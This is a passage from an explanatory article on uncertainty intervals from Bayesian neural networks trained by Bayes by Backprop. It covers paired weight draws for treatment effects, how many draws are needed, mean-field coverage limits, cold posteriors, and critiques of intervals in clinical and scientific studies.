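| $c$ below 1/2 | Same as before any data | Same as before any data |
| $c = 1/2$ | Correct for a suitable $\tau$ | Same as before any data |
| $c$ between 1/2 and 1 | Least-squares fit, ignoring the prior | Same as before any data |
| $c = 1$ | Least-squares fit, ignoring the prior | Correct for a suitable $\tau$ |
| $c$ above 1 | Least-squares fit, ignoring the prior | Zero |

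With 10,000 hidden units and $\tau = 1$, getting the average prediction right requires a multiplier of about 1/100, while getting the spread right requires about 1/10,000, so no multiplier of this form gets both right. Practical networks are nonlinear and of finite width, so the exact thresholds won't apply to them. But the result is a reason to distrust the common practice of tuning the multiplier to minimize prediction error and then taking intervals from the same network.

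## From sampled weight sets to an interval for an output or an effect

After training, every weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. No formula converts thousands of these pairs into a range for one patient's risk, because the weights act through nested nonlinear functions, so users find the range by simulation. They usually draw many weight sets, make a prediction with each, and take quantiles of the predictions as the credible interval, as Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*.

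### Intervals for a prediction

For a 95% credible interval from $S$ weight draws, the steps are:

1. Draw a value for every weight from its normal distribution. Together the values make one complete network.
2. Run this network on the patient's data and store the output.
3. Repeat until there are $S$ outputs.
4. Sort the outputs and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

With 10,000 draws, the interval runs from about the 250th smallest output to about the 9,750th. The average of all the outputs is the point prediction. The procedure assumes nothing about the shape of the outputs' distribution, which is useful for risks because small risks often have a lopsided distribution. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the average could then extend below zero, which is impossible for an interval taken from percentiles of the predicted risks.

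This interval covers only uncertainty about the weights. A predictive interval needs one more random number per draw. If the outcome is a measurement, the network's output for weight set $w_s$ is an average $m_s$ with a noise level $\tau_s$, and the software draws a simulated outcome from $N(m_s, \tau_s^2)$ before it sorts. The variance of the simulated outcomes is the sum of the two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(m_s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\tau_s^2\big]$$

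Suppose a network predicts a patient's blood pressure tomorrow. Across draws, $m_s$ has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5, and the noise always has a standard deviation of 12. The credible interval for the average pressure of such patients is 110 to 130. The simulated outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 12^2} = 13$, so the predictive interval is 95 to 145. Even if more data fixed the weights exactly, the predictive interval would shrink only to about 96 to 144.

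### Intervals for an effect

An effect estimate compares two outputs, one with the treatment and one without it. Consider a model with only two uncertain weights, in which the log-odds of death, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are

$$b + w \times \text{treatment}$$

with treatment equal to 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. Suppose training has produced the distributions $b \sim N(-1, 0.5^2)$ and $w \sim N(-0.6, 0.25^2)$. The 95% credible interval for the risk of death is then 12% to 50% without treatment and 6% to 38% with it.

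These intervals overlap so much that the treatment might seem to make no difference. But most of their width comes from $b$, which affects both risks equally. Four draws are enough to see the pattern:

| Draw | $b$ | $w$ | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 35% | 25% | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.9 | 18% | 8% | −0.9 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 29% | 23% | −0.3 |
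| 4 | −1.3 | −0.7 | 21% | 12% | −0.7 |

In every row the treatment lowers the risk, although the treated risk in draw 1 is higher than the untreated risk in draw 2. The correct procedure is therefore to run each weight set twice, once with the treatment and once without, and take percentiles of the differences. Here $b$ cancels, so the change in log-odds is $w$, with a 95% interval of −1.09 to −0.11. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.34 to 0.90, so treatment lowers the odds throughout the interval.

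If the user instead draws separate weight sets for the treated and untreated runs, $b$ no longer cancels. The variance of the difference rises from 0.0625 to $0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5625$, and the interval becomes three times as wide, running from −2.07 to 0.87. It now includes zero only because of this simulation mistake.

This mistake is easy to make in software because a layer with random weights usually draws new ones each time it runs, so two successive calls to the network give unpaired outputs. Putting both versions of the patient in one batch does not always help, because local reparameterisation and Flipout, which are used to reduce gradient noise in training, give each example its own noise. To pair the outputs, the user has to store and reuse the weight set or reset the random-number generator to the same seed before each run.

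Wu, Valera and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic neural transfer function estimation with Bayesian system identification*, used Bayes by Backprop to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to images, and then searched for the image that would excite each neuron most. Each search started from a random image and improved it in 100 steps, with the seed fixed so that the weights stayed the same throughout. If the weights had changed at every step, the final image would not have been optimized for any one network. They repeated the search for 100 weight draws, which gave them 100 candidate images per neuron and let them test whether a faint feature appeared consistently or only in some draws.

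Paired draws also give the posterior probability of benefit, which is the share of draws in which the treatment lowers the risk. In the two-weight model it is 99.2%; with unpaired draws it would appear to be only 79%. Other summaries of the effect can be computed from the paired draws in the same way. On the scale of risk, the treatment prevents about 10 deaths per 100 patients on average, with a 95% interval of 2 to 19, and the probability that it prevents at least 5 is 87%. All of these figures describe a change in the model's output. Whether the treatment itself causes the change depends on how doctors chose whom to treat.

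For the average effect in a population of $n$ patients, the software computes the average within each draw and takes percentiles afterwards:

$$\Delta_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x_i, 1; w_s) - f(x_i, 0; w_s)\Big]$$

Here $f(x_i, 1; w_s)$ is the output for patient $i$ with treatment under weight set $s$. Each weight set must be applied to all patients. If 1,000 patients follow the two-weight model, the interval for the average change in log-odds is still −1.09 to −0.11, because a weight set that overestimates the benefit does so for every patient. If each patient had separate draws, these errors would cancel and the interval would shrink to between −0.62 and −0.58, which is far too narrow. Unpaired draws instead make the interval for an individual's effect too wide.

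### How many draws

Two users with the same trained network will get slightly different intervals because their random draws differ. For a normally distributed output, the standard error of a 95% endpoint is about $2.67/\sqrt{S}$ times the output's standard deviation:

| Draws | Error of the average | Error of a 95% endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

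The interval's endpoints are noisier than the average because few draws land near them. With 100 draws, only two or three lie beyond each endpoint. Estimating an endpoint as precisely as the average takes about seven times as many draws.

In the treatment example, the upper end of the effect interval is −0.11, with a standard error of 0.07 when estimated from 100 draws. Up to about one user in 20 would therefore get an interval that includes zero. With 1,000 draws, this would almost never happen. Each draw requires only a run of the network and no further training, so there is little reason to stop at 100 when the result could affect a decision.

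More draws reduce only this simulation error, not any error in the variational posterior itself. Suppose that, in the treatment model, a trial provides equal amounts of information about treated and untreated patients, and the prior is very wide. If the untreated group had unusually many deaths by chance, the estimate of $b$ is too high and the estimate of $w$ is too low by the same amount. In the true posterior, $b$ and $w$ are therefore negatively correlated. A mean-field Gaussian can't represent this correlation, and the best one gives $w$ a standard deviation only 71% as large as it should be. Its 95% interval for $w$ contains only 83% of the true posterior probability, and taking more draws doesn't correct this.

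The fault depends on how the designer sets up the inputs. If treated and untreated patients each have their own weight, instead of a shared baseline weight and a weight for the difference, the two weights are independent in the true posterior. The mean-field Gaussian is then exact, and the interval for the effect has the right width.

### Ten thousand draws from a hospital model

Barbieri, Kemp and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Architectures for Predicting Readmission to the ICU*, used 10,000 draws, enough to make simulation error negligible. They trained a network with Bayes by Backprop on records of 45,298 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, 5,495 of which led to readmission within 30 days. The network summarises a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and vital signs as two scores and passes these, with characteristics such as age and sex, to a final layer that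 works like a logistic regression. Each characteristic therefore has a single weight equal to its effect on the log-odds, like $w$ in the treatment example, and no second run is necessary. They estimated an odds ratio for readmission of 1.11 for men compared with women (95% credible interval 1.09 to 1.14) and 0.94 for elective surgery (0.89 to 0.99).

The interval for men is narrower than the data can justify. The standard error of a log odds ratio is smallest when the characteristic divides both the readmitted and the other stays exactly in half. Even then, the usual formula gives

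$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{5{,}495} + \frac{4}{39{,}803}} \approx 0.029$$

which corresponds to an interval of 1.05 to 1.18. The published one is about a third as wide. Repeated stays by the same patients should widen it further, and Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores them.

The assumption that the weights are independent could account for part of the gap, since it narrows the interval by a factor of about 1.4 in the trial example. The weighting of the data could also contribute. Because readmissions were rare, the study's ordinary networks penalized errors on readmitted patients proportionally more. If the Bayesian network did the same, it counted each readmission about seven times, as though the hospital had seen many more of them, which would halve the width of the interval. Together, these two effects would explain nearly all of the gap.

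The prior determined the width of some other intervals. It was the mixture proposed by Blundell and colleagues, whose narrow component had a standard deviation of $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025. A weight drawn from this component has an odds ratio with a 95% range of 0.995 to 1.005. Seven of the published intervals are almost exactly this wide, including those for Hispanic compared with white patients (0.996 to 1.006), single compared with married patients (0.995 to 1.005) and patients insured by Medicaid compared with Medicare (0.992 to 1.002). For these weights, the fitted distribution had nearly the same width as the narrow component. Barbieri and colleagues concluded that the odds were similar for Medicaid and Medicare patients and that marital status made no difference. A hospital with 5,495 readmissions can't measure odds ratios precisely enough to show that any difference is below 1%, although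 a reader could easily take the intervals as proof of that.

### Bands around survival curves

Doctors often want to know how long a patient is likely to live as well as the risk of death by a fixed date. Survival analysis models the time until an event, and it can use censored records, in which the study ended or contact stopped before the event happened. Its main output is a survival curve $S(t)$, the probability that the patient survives beyond time $t$. The Cox model, the standard method, works with the hazard, which is the rate of events at a given moment among people who have not yet had one. It multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a factor that depends on the patient, so that

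$$S(t \mid x) = S_0(t)^{\exp(f(x;\,w))}$$

where $S_0$ is the baseline survival curve. In the original Cox model, $f$ is a weighted sum of the inputs, but a neural network can take its place.

Each weight draw then produces a whole survival curve, and the percentiles of these curves at each time form a band. Suppose the baseline survival is 95% at one year and 80% at five years, and the chosen percentiles of $f$ for some patient are −0.5 and 0.5. The band runs from 92% to 97% at one year and from 69% to 87% at five. The band widens with time even though the uncertainty about $f$ stays the same.

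Qi, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built bands of this kind for individual patients in *Using Bayesian Neural Networks to Select Features and Compute Credible Intervals*. They chose priors that push most weights towards zero, so that the same network could also rank the inputs by importance. They tested the method on two synthetic and three clinical data sets and concluded that the intervals were trustworthy. The paper's code release, *BNN-ISD* (shi-ang), lists the clinical sets as SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients), NACD (cancer patients) and MIMIC (intensive care patients).

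Lillelund, Magris and Pedersen (2024), in *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis*, ran new tests of Qi and colleagues' networks alongside their own. They trained one network by variational inference and others by Monte Carlo dropout. They used two breast-cancer datasets, METABRIC (about 1,900 patients) and SEER (4,024), plus SUPPORT (8,873) and MIMIC-IV (38,520). They calculated the performance measures from 100 draws per patient and plotted a 90% band for one METABRIC patient from 1,000 draws. With 1,000 draws, each edge of the band has a sampling error of about 0.07 standard deviations.

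The patient in the plot survived 135 months. Variational inference predicted a median of 128 months and dropout a median of 122, and the variational band was wider. One patient's outcome isn't enough to tell which width is right. Both bands include more than weight uncertainty because each network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, then draws a random value from that distribution. Lillelund and colleagues include this step to represent aleatoric uncertainty. It makes the bands wider than weight uncertainty alone would, and they would not shrink to zero width even with unlimited data.

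They tested the curves with D-calibration and the bands with C-calibration, which Qi and colleagues had introduced. D-calibration checks whether half the patients die before their predicted median, a tenth die while their predicted survival is still above 90%, and so on, as they would if the curves were right. C-calibration compares the stated levels of credible intervals, from 10% to 90%, with observed coverage. Both tests produce a p-value, and a value below 0.05 counts as a failure.

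| Data set | Curves, variational | Bands, variational | Curves, Qi and colleagues' Cox network | Bands, Qi and colleagues' Cox network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC | 0.059 | 0.796 | 0.101 | 0.812 |
| SEER | 0.678 | 0.487 | 1.000 | 0.489 |
| SUPPORT | below 0.001 | 0.977 | 0.096 | 0.952 |
| MIMIC-IV | below 0.001 | 0.583 | 0.001 | 0.589 |

The bands passed on every data set, including those where the curves failed. Dropout's bands also passed on all four sets, although its curves failed on SUPPORT and MIMIC-IV at every dropout rate. A band around a wrong curve is of little use to a doctor, so these passes are less reassuring than they look.

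C-calibration also seems to distinguish poorly between good and bad models. On SEER, all six networks with bands had p-values between 0.486 and 0.489, although the average gap between their predicted and observed risks ranged from 0.009 to 0.056. On SUPPORT, the variational network ranked patients barely better than chance, giving the patient who died first the worse prognosis in 53% of pairs, compared with 61% for the ordinary network. Yet its p-value for the bands was 0.977, the second highest of the six. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear discrepancy, which can result from a weak test as well as from accurate intervals.

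None of the six networks with bands had curves that passed on all four data sets. Several models without bands did, including the ordinary network and the original Cox model. A third probabilistic method, an ordinary network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, also passed on all four, but it can't produce credible intervals for individual patients. Lillelund and colleagues point out that they had tuned all their networks to rank patients well, which does nothing to ensure calibration.

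### One hundred retrained networks

Some researchers get intervals by training many ordinary networks instead of drawing weights from one Bayesian network. Barbieri, Mehta and colleagues (2021) did this in *Predicting cardiovascular risk from national administrative databases*, using the health records of 2,164,872 New Zealanders aged 30 to 74. Within five years, 61,927 of them had a first heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event. They replaced the weighted sum in a Cox model with a neural network and trained separate networks for women and men.

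To get the intervals, the researchers trained the network for each sex 100 times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights. They used each trained network to calculate the risk of a reference person of average age and deprivation, with no recorded diagnoses or medicines. They then changed one input, such as adding a diagnosis, and recalculated the risk. The change gave a "local" hazard ratio, which holds only for comparisons with that reference person. A hazard ratio of 2 means that events happen at twice the rate. The researchers reported the average hazard ratio over the 100 networks with a 95% confidence interval.

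The comparison within each network is correctly paired because the same weights produce both risks. The 100 networks take the place of weight draws, but the spread among them has a different meaning. The table compares their hazard ratios for women with those from an ordinary Cox model. The ratios differ partly because the networks also adjusted for individual diagnoses and medicines, some of which overlap with the inputs in the table.

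| Characteristic | Women affected | Hazard ratio, 100 networks | Hazard ratio, Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori (compared with European) | 132,802 | 1.96 (1.95 to 1.97) | 1.84 (1.78 to 1.91) |
| Diabetes | 67,143 | 1.39 (1.37 to 1.40) | 2.43 (2.26 to 2.62) |
| Atrial fibrillation | 6,393 | 1.68 (1.66 to 1.69) | 2.54 (2.14 to 3.01) |

In relative terms, the Cox intervals are about seven times as wide as the network intervals for the first two characteristics and 19 times as wide for atrial fibrillation. The Cox interval more than doubles in relative width from diabetes to atrial fibrillation, as it should when the number of patients falls by a factor of ten, but the network interval does not widen. The pattern is similar for individual diagnoses. Tobacco use, recorded for 84,589 women, had a hazard ratio of 2.04 (1.99 to 2.10). A type of lung-disease flare-up recorded for only 1,096 women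 had a hazard ratio of 1.52 (1.47 to 1.58). The second interval is only a third wider than the first in relative terms, though it would be nearly nine times as wide if the number of patients determined the widths.

All 100 networks were trained on the same patients, so their spread measures how much the answer depends on the starting weights. It leaves out how much the answer would change with a different sample of New Zealanders. An ordinary Cox model, for example, has a single best fit, so 100 restarts would give identical hazard ratios and an interval of zero width, even with only 50 patients. A 95% confidence interval for an average over 100 networks is also a tenth as wide as the range of the individual values, and it keeps shrinking as the researchers train more networks. If the published intervals are of this kind, their width depends on the number of networks. A credible interval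 instead settles at a stable width as the number of weight draws grows.

Weight draws come from a posterior that describes which weights are plausible given these patients and the prior, so their spread should be wide when few patients have a condition. But a mean-field Gaussian normally surrounds one solution and leaves out others that training might have reached from a different start. The spread across weight draws and the spread across training runs therefore don't include each other, and a researcher who wanted both could train several Bayesian networks and pool their draws. Refitting on resampled patients, the bootstrap approach that Riley and colleagues used, would capture the variation between samples of patients, and also the effect of the starting weights if each refit began from new ones.

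*Toward ambulatory monitoring of vocal behavior at the physiological level* trained 100 networks to infer how a speaker's voice is being produced from features of its sound, and took a 95% interval from their predictions. Each network had its own starting weights and trained on its own random 70% of the simulated data, so the spread of the predictions reflects some variation in the data. Because these portions overlap heavily, the spread still understates the variation between separate data sets. The study also trained a Bayesian neural network for comparison.

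Retraining is also slow. In the New Zealand study, one pass through the data took about 90 seconds and each network needed ten passes, so training 100 networks would take about 25 hours for each sex. A trained Bayesian network can draw 100 sets of weights and run them on a patient in far less time.

Barbieri and colleagues present the local hazard ratios mainly as a check that the model is biologically plausible, and they warn against reading them as causal effects. For example, women who had received malathion, a treatment for head lice, had a hazard ratio of 1.37, with an interval of 1.33 to 1.41.

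## Laboratory checks of whether the intervals are right

A credible interval from Bayes by Backprop can have the wrong width for two reasons. The fitted distribution may differ from the true posterior, or the true posterior may be misleading because the prior or the network doesn't suit the problem. Researchers check the fit by comparing it with an exact solution or a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They check for errors from either source by counting how often the intervals contain outcomes held out of training.

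### What independence does to the width

Suppose the true posterior of two weights is normal, each weight has variance $v$, and their correlation is $r$. The fitted variance $s^2$ of each weight affects the divergence from this posterior through

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log s^2 + \frac{s^2}{2v(1-r^2)}$$

The first part favours a wide distribution and the second a narrow one. They balance at $s^2 = v(1-r^2)$, the variance of one weight when the other is known. At $r = 0.9$, the fitted standard deviation is 44% of the correct one, and a nominal 95% interval for one weight has only 61% coverage.

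Predictions depend on combinations of weights. The sum of the two weights has a true variance of $2v(1+r)$ and their difference has a true variance of $2v(1-r)$, but the mean-field Gaussian gives both a variance of $2v(1-r^2)$. This is $1-r$ times the correct value for the sum and $1+r$ times the correct value for the difference. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Correlation $r$ | One weight | Sum | Difference |
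|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 46% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 22% | 16% | 99% |

For a negative correlation the last two columns swap, so at $r = -0.9$ the interval for the sum has a coverage of 99%.

In a large network, even weak correlations between weights can matter, and checking the weights one by one would not reveal the problem. If 100 weights all have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the mean-field interval for any single weight has 94% coverage, which looks harmless. The interval for their sum has 43% coverage, because thousands of small covariances add up.

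Statisticians have measured the error in approximate intervals for regression models, which are much simpler than neural networks. *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) describes a simulation with five coefficients, 500 observations and 100 repetitions. Nominal 95% intervals from a mean-field approximation contained the true coefficient 85% to 91% of the time. Expectation propagation, a more accurate approximation, reached 92% to 94%. Each figure has a sampling error of two or three percentage points, but coverage was below 95% for all five coefficients, and larger samples didn't fix this.

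Other regression models give different results. In *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025), mean-field intervals had higher or lower coverage than exact ones, depending on the sign of one parameter. *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) reports coverage close to the nominal 90% for both an average of the coefficients and a contrast between two halves of them.

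### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A network should be less certain in a region without data, even if there are data on both sides of it. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, using noisy points from a sine wave in two separate clusters and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wide ones in the gap. The mean-field fit of the same network gave error bars of similar size in both places, so the problem was the approximation rather than the network.

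A small example shows why independent weights cause this. Many networks use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which returns $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Three such units can form a triangular bump of height $c$ between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = c\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big]$$

Data at $x = -2$ and $x = 2$ contain no information about $c$, because the function is zero there whatever its height. If $c$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the output in the middle of the gap does too, while the output at the data stays fixed. This requires the three output weights, $c$, $-2c$ and $c$, to vary together. If they vary independently with the same standard deviations, the output at $x = 2$ has a standard deviation of 2.55, which ruins the fit. To reduce that to 0.1, training has to shrink all three weights' standard deviations about 25-fold, which also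 reduces the standard deviation in the middle of the gap to 0.02.

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues proved a general limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a line between inputs $p$ and $q$ passes through the origin, any input $r$ on it that is closer to the origin than both satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

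With a standard deviation of 0.1 at both clusters, the standard deviation in the gap can't exceed 0.14. Changing the prior or training method can't raise this limit, because the bound holds for every mean-field Gaussian. The theorem covers only this kind of line and lines that cross a coordinate plane at a right angle, but the researchers saw similar behaviour along lines between random points. They also proved a stricter limit for the usual form of Monte Carlo dropout, where the variance in the gap can't exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends.

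Standard benchmarks miss the problem because they choose test cases at random, so most test cases have training cases nearby. Foong and colleagues made a harder test from a standard collection of regression data sets. They sorted each data set by one input, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third, then repeated this for every input. Mean-field networks had been among the best on random splits. On two of the data sets, about the energy needs of buildings and the condition of ship engines, they failed about as badly as ordinary networks, which scored dozens or hundreds of nats (units of log-likelihood) below the best method. For a normal predictive distribution, an outcome 10 standard deviations from the prediction scores 50 nats lower than an outcome that matches it exactly.

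The best method was a linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a correlated normal distribution around the weights of an ordinary trained network. The computation it needs rises with the cube of the number of weights, so this form suits only small networks. Correlations in the last layer alone may be enough, since the uncertainty in the gap returned when Foong and colleagues fixed the first layer and gave the output weights their exact, correlated posterior. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) presents an efficient way to train networks of this type, which achieved a higher log-likelihood on test data than Bayes by Backprop in the paper's simulations.

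Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) that depth can make up for assuming the weights are independent. If a signal passes through a weight $a$ and then through either $b$ or $c$, the network's overall effects are the products $ab$ and $ac$. These are correlated even if all three weights are independent, because both contain $a$. For example, if each weight has a mean of 1, and the standard deviations are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$ and $c$, the correlation is 0.95.

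Foong, Burt and colleagues agree that a deep mean-field network can in principle widen its intervals in a gap in the training data. They proved that a network of this kind with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances. The dispute is over whether training produces a suitable distribution. In their experiments with deeper networks it often didn't, even from a good starting point. Farquhar and colleagues trained networks with 100 units per layer and found much more uncertainty in the gap with three layers than with one. Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), adds that the three-layer network was still less uncertain there than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It also describes a search over temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data. A deep mean-field network can therefore widen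 its intervals in a gap, but a user with the standard settings may not get this result.

### Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Most of these experiments used small networks because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is slow. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 specialised processors to run it on modern image and text networks. Deep ensembles came closer to its predictive distributions than mean-field variational inference did, although ensembles don't try to approximate a posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted well on data like the training data but surprisingly badly on corrupted images. A method that closely matches it can therefore still fail under distribution shift.

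In *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response*, Pasparakis, Graham-Brady and Shields (2024) compared Bayes by Backprop with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their network takes an image of a fibre-reinforced material and predicts the stress at each of 16,384 pixels when the material is pulled. They trained it on 1,000 images, tested it on 40 and took 1,000 draws with each method. Spread here means the average standard deviation of the predictions across draws.

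| Method | Average error | Average spread | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.386 | 0.169 | 66.5 hours |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.404 | 0.208 | 2 hours |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 16 settings | 0.452 to 0.469 | 0.058 to 0.510 | 2 hours |

Bayes by Backprop was nearly as accurate as the reference and showed uncertainty in similar parts of the image. The spread from dropout varied almost ninefold with the dropout rate and the position of the dropout layers.

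The spread from Bayes by Backprop was 23% wider than the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference, but the two methods weren't approximating the same posterior. Pasparakis and colleagues centred the prior on the weights of an already trained network for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but on zero for Bayes by Backprop. For Bayes by Backprop, they also set the multiplier on the complexity term to $10^{-8}$ to make the two parts of the loss similar in size. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of assuming independent weights from the effects of these choices.

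The table also allows a rough check against the true stresses, which the researchers calculated with a conventional simulation. If the errors are normally distributed and the standard deviations are correct, the average error should be about 0.8 times the average standard deviation. That would be 0.17 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.14 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the actual average errors were 2.4 and 2.9 times as large. The noise assumed in the model, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, explains only part of the gap. Both methods were overconfident about the stresses, although they roughly agreed with each other.

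### When the exact posterior is the wrong target

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that even an exact 95% credible interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every true value. In a model with a single weight, a prior of $N(0,1)$ and one observation with a noise variance of 1, the exact interval contains the true weight in 99% of repeated experiments if that weight is 0, 78% if it is 2, and 41% if it is 3. Coverage averages 95% only if the true weights follow the prior distribution. Nobody knows how often each weight value of a neural network "occurs", so its prior is chosen largely for convenience.

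Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) found a more practical sign of trouble in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled from artificially sharpened versions of the posterior,

$$P_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

where $T = 1$ gives the true posterior and a lower temperature $T$ concentrates the distribution on the best weights. Their image and text networks predicted best at temperatures well below 1. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect.

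Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes it to how researchers build image datasets. They keep images that several people label the same way, so each label carries more information than the model assumes. Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect largely to data augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of training images, and didn't need a cold posterior when they trained without augmentation. Other researchers attribute it to the priors.

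The dispute matters for intervals because sharpening the posterior narrows them. For a normal posterior, a temperature of 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 32% of the original. If the original posterior was right, a nominal 95% interval for a weight then covers the true value 46% of the time. A user who tunes the temperature for the best average prediction may therefore get worse intervals.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, avoided the sampling problem with a prior that restricts a network's inner weights to a finite list of settings, 200,000 in the main experiments. For each setting, the posterior of the output weights has an exact formula, so the full predictive distribution is a weighted sum of known normal distributions. This predictive distribution had several separate peaks for many network sizes. An approximation around one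 good solution, such as a mean-field Gaussian, would capture only one of them.

Fisher and Marzouk also built sets of inner weights that fitted the training data equally well but made different predictions for new cases. With these sets, the predictive distribution didn't narrow when the network and the training set grew in proportion. They conclude that the full Bayesian prediction may itself be poorly calibrated. Their priors differ from the continuous priors ordinarily used, which might fill the space between the peaks. They point out that even if continuous priors did so, an approximation around a single solution would still understate the uncertainty.

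### Tests against outcomes

Coverage on new data can be measured without knowing the true posterior. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) measured it for ten inference methods in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*. They found that log-likelihood on test data, the usual score at the time, could be misleading about the quality of the uncertainty. Elaborate approximations meant to capture the structure of the posterior didn't reliably do better than simple ones.

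In *Providing Machine Learning Potentials with High Quality Uncertainty Estimates*, a newer test from chemistry, Sumer, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) trained a Bayes by Backprop network to predict the energies of molecules. They compared it with an ensemble of nine ordinary networks on 318 new molecules, drawing 20 sets of weights from the Bayes by Backprop network for each molecule. The two methods were similarly accurate, but the ensemble's error was larger than its stated standard deviation for almost every molecule, while the Bayes by Backprop network's error was usually smaller.

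Sumer and colleagues consider this an advantage because the stated range nearly always includes the correct energy. But if a standard deviation is the right size and the errors are normally distributed, about a third of the errors should exceed it. The ensemble's ranges were too narrow, and those of Bayes by Backprop were probably too wide. For paracetamol, the ensemble's standard deviation rose tenfold, from 0.02 electronvolts for a stable shape of the molecule to 0.2 for an unstable one, where predictions were worse. The Bayesian network's rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. A chemist deciding which molecules need a slower, more exact calculation might therefore find the ensemble more useful, even though its standard deviations are too small.

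In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) studied calibration under distribution shift by distorting test images with blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Every method became less well calibrated as the distortion grew, and good calibration on clean images didn't predict good calibration on distorted ones. Deep ensembles performed best overall. Mean-field variational inference did well on small image collections but was hard to train on larger ones. The practical lesson was to test directly on shifted data, which applies equally when a model moves between hospitals.

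In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced a software package for uncertainty methods and used it to compare more than 20 of them. Their Bayesian network used a mean-field Gaussian distribution over its weights, with 100 weight draws. They tested the network on CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes.

In selective prediction, the network makes no prediction for a growing share of the images, starting with those whose predictions are most uncertain. The score is its average accuracy on the rest. The second test measures how well uncertainty separates familiar images from images of a very different kind. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

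| Method | Selective prediction, CIFAR-10 | Selective prediction, ImageNet | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 | Unfamiliar images, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.993 | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.779 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.982 | 0.930 | 0.835 | 0.778 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.990 | 0.921 | 0.894 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.997 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.820 |
| Ten Bayesian networks with different priors | 0.988 | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.823 |

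On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network did worse than an ordinary one at both selective prediction and recognising unfamiliar images. On ImageNet, it was slightly better at selective prediction and no better at recognising unfamiliar images. One likely reason for the difference is that the ImageNet network began from pretrained weights and had a prior centred on them, whereas the CIFAR-10 network learned from scratch. Pooling ten Bayesian networks improved every score, as expected if each fit covers only one of several good solutions, but it took roughly ten times as much training.

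The Bayesian network also did poorly in active learning, where a model chooses which examples a human should label next. On one data set of numerical records, its average accuracy was 32% when it chose the examples with the most epistemic uncertainty, while an ordinary network that chose at random reached 88%. On another data set, however, the Bayesian network beat random choice, 96% to 93%.

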